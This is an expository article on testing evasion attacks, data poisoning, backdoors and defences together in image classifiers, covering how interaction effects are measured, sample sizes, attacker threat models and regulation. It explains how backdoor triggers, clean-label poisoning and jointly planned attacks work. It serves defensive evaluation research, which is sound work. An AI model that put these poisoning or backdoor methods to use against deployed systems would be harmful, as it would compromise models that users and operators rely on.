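# Testing Evasion Attacks, Data Poisoning and Defences in Combination

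## Evasion, poisoning and defences, and why they are studied separately

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of the field concerns two kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, slight changes to the pixels in a picture of a cat can make a classifier label it as a truck. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers have proposed many defences against each kind of attack, but have mostly tested them one at a time, on a model that faces a single attack.

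A model in use may have poisoned training data, users who send it altered inputs, and several defences that nobody designed to work together, all at the same time. Combined testing means applying such attacks and defences to the same model and checking whether the result differs from what we would expect from separate tests. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

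### One classifier, from data collection to use

Suppose a company wants a classifier that recognises road signs. It gathers photographs from the web and from a contractor, and pays people to label them. It then trains a neural network on the labelled photographs, measures the network's accuracy on photographs it held back, and installs the network in a car to classify images from the car's camera.

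Poisoning happens while the training data is being gathered. Anyone who can get photographs or labels into the training set can attempt it, whether by posting pictures where the company's scraper will pick them up or by working for the contractor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, sorts these attacks by what the attacker wants. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the classifier worse at everything. The crudest method is to flip labels, for example by labelling some of the stop signs "yield". In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks certain pictures beforehand, such as photographs of the stop sign at one junction, and makes the network misclassify those while it classifies other signs normally.

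A backdoor attack works through a pattern called the trigger. For example, the attacker adds a small yellow square to some of the training photographs and labels all of them "speed limit 80". The network learns to connect the square with the label, so anyone who sticks a yellow square on a stop sign can make the network read it as a speed limit. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, write the attacker's goal as two conditions, $f(x) = y$ and $f(x + \Delta) = t$, where $f$ is the trained network, $x$ a photograph, $y$ its true label, $\Delta$ the trigger and $t$ the attacker's chosen label. The first condition makes a backdoor hard to notice, because the company finds nothing wrong when it measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test photographs that the network gets right.

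A person checking the training set might still spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit 80". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering the photographs and leaving every label correct. In one technique, feature collision, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a real speed-limit sign until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the stop sign the attacker wants misread. After training, the network classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Cinà and colleagues point out that the technique fails if the company retrains the whole network and not just the final layer, because the representations the attacker matched then shift.

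The company's model can also contain a backdoor even if all the company's own photographs are clean. The company may download a pretrained network that somebody else has poisoned, or pay an outside firm to do all the training, and that firm could insert the backdoor.

Evasion comes later, once the network's weights are fixed. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to a photograph $x$ such that $f(x + \delta) \neq y$. An attacker who knows the weights can compute how each pixel affects the network's error, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, trim the total change back to the permitted size, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, a standard evasion attack. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can estimate the same directions by sending many queries, or train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting adversarial example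 on the real one.

A backdoor attack and an evasion attack can look much alike when the network is in use, since both add something to a picture. They differ in when the attacker chooses the addition. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger before training, and training creates the weakness, while an evasion attacker searches for a weakness that the trained network already has.

### How large a change is

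An evasion attack is only meaningful if it makes a small change to the input, so researchers need a way to measure the change. They mostly use four measures, called norms. For example, an image might have three pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Change A adds 0.3 to the first pixel, leaves the second unchanged and subtracts 0.4 from the third. Change B adds 0.2 to all three.

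| Norm | What it measures | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| L2 | straight-line distance between old and new image | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Change B is larger under L0, but change A is larger under the other three norms. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the tester allows the attacker. Of the two changes, a budget of 0.25 under L∞ allows only B, and a budget of 2 under L0 allows only A. A figure for robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still gets right under attack, therefore needs to be reported with its norm and budget.

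The German Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), produced with two Fraunhofer research institutes and the companies TÜViT and neurocat, warns that a system with a defence built for one norm may remain open to attacks under another. It adds that none of these norms matches human eyesight well. For example, turning a road sign by a few degrees changes a great many pixels, but a driver would hardly notice.

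### Where the defences enter

Data filtering comes first in the sequence. The company looks for suspicious training examples and discards them before training. Cinà and colleagues reason that poison has to differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so it should show up as an outlier, often in the network's internal representations when the pixels look normal. Attackers can counter this by placing several poisoned examples close together, so that none of them stands alone.

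During training the company can use adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion. For each batch of photographs it runs an evasion attack on the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered photographs their correct labels. It then attacks the adjusted network afresh, and so on until training ends. In symbols, the company picks weights $\theta$ to solve

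$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The formula fixes a norm and a budget, and it assumes the labels $y$ are correct. If some of those labels are poisoned, the company trains its network to give the wrong answer on those examples even when the inputs are perturbed within the budget.

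Before release, the company can inspect the finished network. Some methods search for a small pattern that switches many photographs to the same label, on the assumption that such a pattern is probably a trigger. The company can also try certification, which uses a proof instead of a test against known attacks. For evasion, the proof usually gives a certified radius, meaning that no change to a given photograph smaller than that radius, measured in the stated norm, can alter the network's label.

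Proofs against poisoning are harder, because they have to cover every network that tampered data could have produced. One approach is to split the training photographs into 100 separate piles, train a small classifier on each, and take the majority vote. Each poisoned photograph can change at most one vote. If 70 classifiers vote "stop" and 30 vote "speed limit", an attacker would have to corrupt at least 20 photographs even to force a tie. In 2022 the Federal Office for Information Security found that most certification work dealt with evasion and only a few publications dealt with poisoning.

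The last type of defence is the detector, which checks inputs while the classifier is in use. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives STRIP as a typical example. STRIP overlays other pictures on the incoming one and checks how much the classifier's predictions vary. They vary widely for an ordinary photograph, but tend to stay on the attacker's label when the picture contains a trigger, because the network responds only to the trigger.

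Each of these defences covers one part of the path. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that adversarial training may make a classifier robust to small changes in each input yet leave a backdoor undetected, while removing outliers from the training data guarantees nothing about how the classifier behaves near a given input. A company worried about both threats will want both defences, but there has been far less research on whether they still work when combined.

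### The silos, and four explanations for them

According to Chapter 3 of the German study, research questions get narrower as the field specialises, and researchers end up working in "independent silos". They rarely run evasion attacks on models trained with poisoned data, keep to one or two norms, and seldom ask whether a result would hold on another set of images. The Federal Office for Information Security attributes this to the size of the task. Just five options each for data, model, attack, norm, budget and defence would make 15,625 combinations, and even a broad comparison of norms is often too much for one publication.

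There is a practical reason to study them separately. A researcher can train one network and run any number of evasion attacks on it, but must retrain whenever the poison changes, and adversarial training makes each run slower. Testing poisoning and evasion together therefore multiplies the amount of training needed.

The size of the full grid explains why nobody tests all of it, but not why so few people test even one combination. A group that has already trained a poisoned network can try a standard evasion attack on it with little extra work. Testing is also narrow where there are few combinations to cover. Cinà and colleagues found around fifty defences tested against simple patch triggers and eleven tested against triggers that are natural features of a scene. Only about one defence in six had been tested against more than one kind of trigger, although changing the trigger adds little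 work to an experiment.

The two literatures also assume different attackers. In the usual set-up that Chen and Liu describe, a backdoor attacker can alter the training data but knows nothing about the model, whereas the strongest evasion attacker knows every weight and leaves the data alone. Anyone who combines the two attacks has to decide whether they come from one attacker with both powers or two acting independently, and the answer affects what counts as a fair test. The Federal Office for Information Security advises engineers to draw up a separate threat model, a list of the attacker's aims, powers and knowledge, for each stage of a system's life. This is sensible, but an engineer who does so could easily end up with a different attacker for each stage.

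I doubt the assumptions were ever a real obstacle, though.

These divisions are conventions, and attackers don't have to follow them. A backdoor attack, for example, requires someone to tamper with both the training data and the input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes its categories of attacker as "not mutually exclusive". In its example, a person with no inside knowledge poisons a public web page, waits for a language model system to retrieve it, and uses the resulting behaviour to gain further access.

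Separate benchmarks may also help to keep the fields apart. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under evasion attacks, and BackdoorBench compares backdoor attacks with backdoor defences. A group can enter either comparison without running any experiments on the other threat. But the dates suggest that benchmarks did not cause the split. BackdoorBench appeared in 2022, when the German study was already describing silos and Cinà and colleagues could find no coherent benchmark for poisoning defences.

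The remaining possible explanation is that single-threat results are easier to publish. A paper on one threat can report a single number that beats the previous best, whereas a joint study tends to produce mixed results. According to *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), most research goes into making individual attacks more successful or better concealed, and into countermeasures to them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) even presents its narrow scope as an advantage. It criticises earlier surveys for covering too much, including evasion, and deliberately leaves out defences to treat poisoning attacks in more depth. This evidence is consistent with the explanation but circumstantial, because it shows what people publish and reveals little about what reviewers would have rejected.

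The German explanation best accounts for the lack of large studies that vary everything at once. Any group studying poisoning could have run a small joint experiment, so habit and reward seem likelier reasons why those are missing.

### How rare joint studies are

In a 2022 survey of about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, Cinà and colleagues wrote that "only a few works study evasion and poisoning together", and named six. One proposes a defence against both backdoors and adversarial examples. Another shows that adversarial examples are effective for poisoning when they are added to a training set with their original labels. A third finds that evasion tends to succeed less often where a backdoor works well, and vice versa. A fourth uses poisoning to shrink the certified radius of models with provable defences against evasion. The other two are theoretical.

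Surveys of neighbouring areas reached similar conclusions over the next two years. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviewed how a defence against one risk can raise or lower another. It found no effective framework for explaining these side effects and proposed one. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, compared eight earlier surveys of models that write and analyse program code and judged that none covered the connections between risks.

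Papers were still making this complaint in 2025. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* calls studying attacks in isolation "the most common practice" in the field. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey of models that combine images, text and other kinds of data, describes the literature on defences as "very fragmented". *Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for measuring how defences affect risks they were not built for. It notes that most defences address a single risk, and that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind these side effects "is still missing".

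The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *SoK* (2026), a different review from the one by Duddu and colleagues, sets out a threat model for attackers who collude at different points in the making and use of a model. It draws on 95 papers about evasion and 53 about poisoning and backdoors, but these were collected to show that the threat model fits many cases, so the totals don't show how many papers treat both. Work on proofs has gone further in combining the threats. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) observe that earlier proofs based on random noise covered only specific threat models when applied to training data. Their own method handles corrupted training examples, altered labels and altered test inputs in one calculation. Some research therefore now addresses the combination, but the judgements from 2025 describe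 a field that still mostly works on one threat at a time, and none of these later works repeats the 2022 tally for evasion and poisoning.

### Two neglected questions

The Federal Office for Information Security identifies two questions that it thinks research has neglected and that its own experiments began to address. One is whether poisoning changes how sensitive a network is to evasion. It might, because a classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label, and poisoning moves the boundaries that evasion pushes pictures across. Poisoning could move a boundary closer to ordinary stop signs, so that an evasion attacker needs a smaller change, or farther away, so that the attacker needs a larger one, and we can't predict which from the geometry alone.

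The other question is whether detectors of adversarial examples also catch poisoned inputs. The German study offers some hope, since poisoned examples are sometimes very close to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different pictures. A defence against one might then work against the other. But a detector might work by flagging pictures whose label changes under slight noise, on the theory that an adversarial example lies just across a decision boundary. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports that the labels of pictures with a trigger are unusually stable under noise, blur and partial covering, so such a detector could miss the yellow square. In targeted poisoning, the stop sign that the network misreads is an ordinary photograph, so a detector has no tampering to find.

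## How to define and measure an interaction

Testing whether poisoning makes a network easier to evade requires four measurements. The company trains one road-sign network on clean photographs and another on poisoned ones. It then tests each network on unaltered photographs and on photographs that an evasion attacker has changed. This table gives invented accuracies for the four cases.

| | Unaltered inputs | Evasion attack |
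|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | A00 = 0.90 | A01 = 0.30 |
| Poisoned training data | A10 = 0.60 | A11 = 0.15 |

An interaction is a gap between the measured A11 and the value predicted from the other three cells. A11 is the lowest of the four, but it would be even without an interaction, since two unrelated attacks also do more harm together than either does alone. The two common ways to predict A11 can give different values.

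### Adding losses or multiplying shares

One way is to add the losses. Poisoning alone costs 0.30 of accuracy and evasion alone costs 0.60, so together they should cost 0.90 and leave nothing. In general, the prediction is $A_{00} - (A_{00} - A_{10}) - (A_{00} - A_{01})$, which simplifies to $A_{10} + A_{01} - A_{00}$. Subtracting the measured value gives the additive interaction:

$$I = A_{10} + A_{01} - A_{00} - A_{11}$$

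If I is positive, the network does worse than predicted and the attacks are reinforcing. Here I = 0.60 + 0.30 − 0.90 − 0.15 = −0.15, so the attacks are offsetting.

The other way is to multiply the shares of accuracy that survive. Poisoning leaves two-thirds of the original accuracy and evasion leaves one-third, which predicts 0.90 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.20. Dividing the measured value by this prediction gives a ratio:

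$$R = \frac{A_{11} \times A_{00}}{A_{10} \times A_{01}}$$

A ratio below 1 means reinforcing. Here R is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, so the same four numbers now show reinforcement.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this problem, which is familiar in epidemiology, with data on smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline risk predicts 1.5% for both exposures, far below the actual risk, while multiplying the baseline by the two separate risk ratios predicts 5.8%, above the actual risk.

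Some algebra shows exactly when the two measures disagree:

$$R < 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad I > -\frac{(A_{00} - A_{10})(A_{00} - A_{01})}{A_{00}}$$

In the road-sign example the right-hand side is −0.20, so any I between −0.20 and 0 counts as offsetting by addition and reinforcing by multiplication. The formula also implies that R must be below 1 if both attacks do harm and I is zero. VanderWeele and Knol point out more generally that two factors which each have an effect must interact on some scale. Claiming that two attacks interact, without naming the scale, therefore adds little to the claim that both of them work.

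Following individual photographs through all four cells shows where the predictions come from. Suppose the 1,000 test photographs divide as follows.

| Photographs | Neither attack | Poisoning | Evasion | Both | Contribution to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| 50 | right | right | right | wrong | +1 |
| 400 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 100 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0 |
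| 200 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −1 |
| 100 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Two hundred of the photographs fail under poisoning alone and also under evasion alone. Addition counts these twice, so it predicts too much harm. It would be correct if the two attacks broke entirely different photographs. Multiplication assumes that the two sets of failures overlap by chance, meaning that a photograph that survives poisoning is no more likely than any other to survive evasion. The overlap in this table is exactly what chance would produce, so R falls below 1 only because 50 photographs survive each attack alone but fail under both together.

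Those 50 photographs are the most direct evidence of a joint effect. A tester can list such cases, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer that they exist, because the same person can't be observed both as a smoker and as a non-smoker.

### Choosing the scale before the test

The additive measure suits a company that wants to know how many more signs its network will misread. VanderWeele and Knol prefer it for much the same reason when deciding where a health intervention would prevent the most disease. The ratio suits a researcher who wants to know whether the attacks strengthen each other more than chance overlap would explain.

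The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts right or wrong answers. The error rates in the example are 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85. Multiplying the baseline error by the two proportional increases (0.10 × 4 × 7) predicts an error rate of 2.8, which is impossible, and the ratio of measured to predicted error is 0.30. For errors, a ratio below 1 means offsetting, so the conclusion reverses again. I is −0.15 with either count.

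A tester who calculates all of these after the experiment can report whichever supports the preferred conclusion. The tester should therefore choose the scale in advance and publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the others. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, found that medical authors often give too little information to judge the size and statistical significance of an interaction on both scales.

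No choice of scale helps much when accuracy is already close to zero. If evasion alone left accuracy at 0.20 in the example, addition would predict 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.10. Even if the combined attacks caused every photograph to be misclassified, I would be −0.10, so it could never indicate reinforcement. The ratio R could still change, but it would depend on only a few photographs. If evasion alone left 10 of 1,000 photographs correctly classified, the prediction for both attacks would be about 7, and measuring 3 instead of 7 would lower R from about 1 to under a half.

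Strong attacks easily create this situation. The Federal Office for Information Security ran AutoAttack, a standard set of evasion attacks, on a network that reads chest X-rays. For most of the budgets it tried, accuracy was near zero after five iterations. A tester who wants to detect reinforcement needs a budget small enough that the two separate losses add up to less than A00.

### How much data an interaction needs

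Another 1,000 photographs would give slightly different accuracies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the standard error of a share of right answers as $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, where n is the number of test items. An interaction combines the errors of four cells:

$$\text{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.1275}{1000}} \approx 0.026$$

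The standard error of I is 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to −0.10. The 95% interval for R, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is 0.62 to 0.90. Neither interval includes the value for no interaction, so a larger test set would not settle the disagreement between the two measures.

The calculation assumes a different random sample of photographs in each cell. A tester would normally use the same photographs in all four, and can then compare results photograph by photograph. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. To do the same with four cells, the tester calculates each photograph's contribution to I, as in the last column of the table above, then divides the standard deviation of those contributions by $\sqrt{n}$. For that table the standard error falls to 1.5 points, the same reduction as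 almost tripling the number of photographs.

Photographs that resemble each other have the opposite effect. Ten frames of the same stop sign carry less information than ten different signs. Miller found that on one reading test where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Detecting a small interaction takes much more data than detecting the effects of the attacks themselves. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true interaction must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 independent photographs per cell, that is about 7 points. Detecting an interaction of 2 points would take about 13,000 per cell.

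*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains the number in its title. Estimating the average effect of a treatment involves comparing two halves of the data, while estimating an interaction involves comparing four quarters, which doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the effect, estimating it with the same precision relative to its size takes 4² = 16 times the data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the effect then has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Interactions that reach significance in such an experiment are, on average, estimated to be more than three times their true size.

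The factor of 16 depends on these assumptions. Attack papers usually compare only cells A00 and A10. An interaction as large as the difference between those two cells needs twice as much data as that comparison, and one half as large needs 8 times as much.

Researchers can overlook this problem if they test each half of the table separately. Suppose poisoning lowers one network's score by 5 points and another's by 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the 5-point drop is statistically significant, but the difference between the drops is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is no evidence of an interaction. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, names this mistake as one reason so many small studies claim to have found interactions.

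Testing on more photographs does not reduce variation between training runs. The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so a different seed gives a different network. Poisoning can also be erratic. The Federal Office for Information Security used Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack, on two of its X-ray networks with the same number of poisoned images, running 60 iterations on one and 40 on the other. The first network then classified 689 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the second 425. The agency calls the attack unreliable and suspects the software implementation is the cause. The 26-point gap suggests that a standard error of 2.6 points greatly understates the uncertainty.

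The remedy is to repeat the whole table with several seeds, using the same seed for the clean and poisoned networks each time, and calculate I for every repeat. For example, five repeats might give −0.20, −0.05, −0.18, −0.22 and −0.10. The average is still −0.15, but the 95% interval now runs from about −0.24 to −0.06. That interval covers variation in training but not in the choice of photographs, because every repeat used the same ones. Five repeats require training ten networks instead of two.

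### Worst case for the attacker's choices, average for chance

In an ordinary factorial experiment, such as a crop trial of fertiliser and watering, the experimenter sets the factors and averages over everything else. An attacker chooses too, and picks whatever does the most harm. The tester should therefore average over seeds, which nobody chooses to cause harm, and take the lowest accuracy over the attacks that the threat model allows:

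$$A_{11} = \min_{p} \; \underset{s}{\text{mean}} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{e} \; c_i(p, s, e) \right]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the network trained with poison p and seed s still classifies photograph i correctly under evasion attack e, and 0 otherwise. The minimum over p is outside the average because a poisoner has to choose p before training, without knowing how the seed will turn out. An evasion attacker who can see the finished network may pick a different attack for each photograph, so the quantity in brackets is that network's union accuracy.

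Taking the worst case can change the sign of an interaction. Suppose the company tests two kinds of poison.

| | No evasion | Evasion | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.90 | 0.50 | |
| Poison P | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Poison Q | 0.80 | 0.15 | +0.25 |

An attacker limited to poisoning would use P, but one who can also alter inputs would use Q. The worst-case interaction uses 0.60 for P and 0.15 for Q, which gives 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.90 − 0.15 = +0.05. It measures how much more an attacker gains by combining attacks than the best separate attacks would suggest. Because the +0.05 mixes two poisons, someone studying why the attacks interact should use the same poison across the table.

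The worst of many noisy results is partly due to chance. A tester can guard against this by picking the worst poison on one set of training runs and measuring it on new ones. A tester who checks many pairs of attacks for significance also needs a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, makes this kind of correction across all the comparisons a user runs, including any the user might not want to report.

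### Attacks that co-occur and attacks planned together

A poisoner and an evasion attacker can attack the same network without coordinating. The tester must then decide what the evasion attacker knows. If the attacker prepares the altered photographs on a clean copy of the network, A11 partly measures whether those alterations still work on a poisoned one. If the attacker can see the poisoned network's weights, the tester must rerun the evasion attack on that network. Otherwise the poison may seem to offset the evasion attack only because the attack was prepared on a different network.

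A single attacker, or two who cooperate, can also design an evasion attack and a poisoning attack to suit each other. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) built such an attack in *A Tale of Evil Twins*. It adjusts a chosen picture so that the network is more likely to give it the attacker's label, retrains the network on data that includes copies of the adjusted picture, and repeats both steps, typically for fewer than 20 rounds. Limits on both steps keep the picture looking normal and the network's other answers mostly unchanged.

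On images of skin lesions, the network's confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when only the image was altered, about 0.4 when only the network was altered, and more than 0.8 when the attack combined both changes. If the two effects simply added, the confidence would be at most 0.65, so they reinforce each other on the additive scale. Pang and colleagues attribute the gain to a stronger threat model, in which the attacker optimises both changes jointly.

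These three figures can't show how much of the gain came from planning. That takes a fifth measurement, in which the tester combines a picture and a network that were prepared separately. In terms of accuracy, the result splits into two parts:

$$I_{\text{planned}} = I_{\text{co-occurring}} + \left( A_{11}^{\text{co-occurring}} - A_{11}^{\text{planned}} \right)$$

The term in brackets is the extra harm from coordination. It could be large even if the separately prepared attacks offset each other, so a defence that copes with attacks that coincide by chance may still fail against a planned pair. *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024), a study of power systems, identifies "strategic value in assuming a strong attacker" when designing defences. A company estimating its losses from unrelated attackers would need the figure for co-occurring attacks instead.

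### One experiment, several answers

The same table works when one factor is a defence. I is then the defence's benefit on clean data minus its benefit on poisoned data, so a positive value means that poisoning undermines the defence. Other authors use related terms more loosely, without a prediction for the combined result. *Amulet* calls any side effect of a defence on another risk an unintended interaction, which can be found just by comparing results with and without the defence. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) say that two defences conflict if one overrides the other's changes or removes a weakness that the other relies on.

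The sign of an interaction can also depend on what the tester measures. The Federal Office for Information Security published full results for four X-ray networks, with and without adversarial training and with and without Bullseye Polytope poisoning. The poisoner wanted the networks to label healthy patients as having COVID-19. The last column shows the interactions calculated from the agency's counts for 1,000 test images, 512 of them from healthy patients. In the two rows that count COVID-19 labels, a higher figure means more harm, so the signs in the formula are reversed to keep positive meaning reinforcing.

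| Measure | Undefended, clean data | Undefended, poisoned | Adversarially trained, clean data | Adversarially trained, poisoned | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 71.9% | −11.3 |
| Healthy patients labelled COVID-19 | 4.3% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 7.0% | −0.8 |
| All patients labelled COVID-19 | 14.2% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 22.2% | +16.5 |

Adversarial training appears to cancel the damage from poisoning when measured by clean accuracy, but robust accuracy suggests the opposite. Without poisoning, the adversarially trained network kept its accuracy above 60% under every evasion attack, much better than the undefended network, but after poisoning it was only slightly better. These figures illustrate how measures can disagree, but they are weak evidence about adversarial training itself because each cell contains a single network and the poisoning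 was unreliable.

The two counts of COVID-19 labels differ because the agency judged the attack's success by the total number of such labels. Poisoning added 211 of these labels in the adversarially trained networks, but 112 of those went to patients who had COVID-19 and whom the unpoisoned network had missed. An attack success rate should count only healthy patients given the wrong label, and by that measure there was almost no interaction.

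## How to choose which combinations to test

A tester can use a table of four accuracies to answer one question about one pair of attacks. The company with the road-sign network has many pairs to choose from, and should first rule out those that no attacker could carry out.

### Which attackers could combine attacks

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for ranking the risks to a machine-learning system, lists nearly 80 attacks and what an attacker needs for each. This table simplifies part of that list.

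| Attack | Alters training data | Alters labels | Alters inputs in use | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning with false labels | yes | yes | no | training data or similar data |
| Backdoor with false labels | yes | yes | yes | training data or similar data |
| Clean-label backdoor | yes | no | yes | training data or similar data |
| Evasion using the weights | no | no | yes | the network's weights |
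| Evasion by queries | no | no | yes | the network's answers |
| Evasion through a substitute network | no | no | yes | similar data |

A backdoor attacker already has to alter both the training data and the inputs. Adding an evasion attack through a substitute network requires only some photographs of road signs, so this is the easiest combination for a single attacker. A dishonest labeller at the contractor, however, may never get near a car's camera and would need an accomplice to alter the inputs.

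Sometimes one action gives an attacker access to both a model's inputs and its training data. In one system that Shapira and colleagues assess, a model scores product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker can post reviews. A posted review is an input to the model, and it also becomes training data if the shop later retrains the model on its reviews.

Another case is federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train one network together. A server sends everyone the current network, each participant trains it on private data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A dishonest participant can therefore both poison the training and see the weights. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) suggests that this attacker could use targeted poisoning to make the network vulnerable to particular adversarial examples, or indiscriminate poisoning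 to make adversarial training less effective. The paper adds that finding backdoors may not be enough, and proposes combining adversarial training with protections such as robust averaging, which limits the effect of extreme contributions. At the time, it called this line of work "speculative and unexplored".

The survey also lists details of an attacker's access that change what counts as a fair test. One phone among hundreds of millions may join only a single round of training, while a hospital in a small group may join every round and adjust its poison as training proceeds. A participant who leaves early has only an old copy of the weights. To simulate that attacker, the company should prepare the adversarial examples on a network saved partway through training and test them on the finished network.

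If two attackers are unconnected, the company should test their attacks in combination when each attack is likely enough on its own. For example, somebody may post poisoned photographs online, and a year later somebody else may put a sticker on a sign.

### Scoring feasibility

FRAME turns such judgements into numbers. The owner of a system picks one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Some of the answers give scores from 0 to 1 for 18 feasibility factors, such as how easily this attacker could change the training data. The feasibility of attack $a$ is the product of the scores for the factors it needs:

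$$F(a) = \prod_{f \in M(a)} \text{score}(f)$$

where $M(a)$ is the set of those factors. FRAME rescales this figure, multiplies it by the attack's success rate in published experiments and by the harm the attack would do, and reports a risk from 0 to 10. It also sets some attacks to zero outright. For example, an attack that needs the network's confidence scores gets zero if users see only the final label.

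Shapira and colleagues score each attack separately, but their formula extends to pairs. Suppose a backdoor attack needs access to training data (0.5) and to inputs (0.8), and a query-based evasion attack needs access to inputs (0.8) and to the network's answers (0.5). Each attack scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. An attacker who combines them needs three kinds of access, so the pair should score 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. Multiplying the two attacks' scores would give 0.16, which is too low because it counts access to inputs twice. The scores can rank pairs, but they can't show how often an attack will happen because they aren't probabilities.

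The evidence for FRAME's rankings is favourable but limited. Three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across six real systems. The systems' owners saw the highest-ranked attacks and said whether they agreed, which is a poor way to find attacks the rankings missed. A language model took the success rates from papers, and the 50 records checked had an average accuracy of 0.8. The printed formula for harm also seems to be wrong, since it gives lower values for more severe harm, contrary to the description beside it.

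A larger problem for combined testing is that Shapira and colleagues assume adversarial training has no effect on risks it wasn't designed for, which is one of the things a combined test has to check. When they add this defence to the review-scoring system, they multiply the risk from evasion by 0.3, the attack's success rate after such training, so the highest score falls from 5.984 to 1.795. They leave the scores for attacks on privacy and processing time unchanged. FRAME is useful for removing impossible combinations, but a low score is a weak reason to skip a pair that is merely difficult.

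### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A provider may therefore need several defences in one system, but the article doesn't explicitly require testing them together.

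These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the road-sign network.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, in 2025. It classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, such as control of training data or of the inputs to a finished model. According to the taxonomy, an organisation may be unable to maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness at once and will usually have to accept trade-offs. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't prescribe which combinations to test. Shapira and colleagues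 similarly complain that the 2024 edition leaves system owners to set their own priorities.

### Counting the runs

Even a modest programme is large. Suppose the company picks six evasion attacks and runs each under two norms with three budgets. That makes 36 evasion settings, or 37 with unaltered inputs. The other choices are:

- five options for defending against evasion: none, a detector, compressing each image before classification, adversarial training under L∞, and adversarial training under L2
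- three poisoning options: none, a backdoor, and clean-label poisoning
- three options for defending against poisoning: none, filtering the training data, and pruning, which removes parts of the trained network that clean images rarely activate
- three tasks: road signs, chest X-rays and skin lesions
- five random seeds

The last four lines and the evasion defences give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 675 defended models. Testing each under 37 evasion settings takes 24,975 evaluations. Without the seeds, there are 135 defended models and 4,995 configurations.

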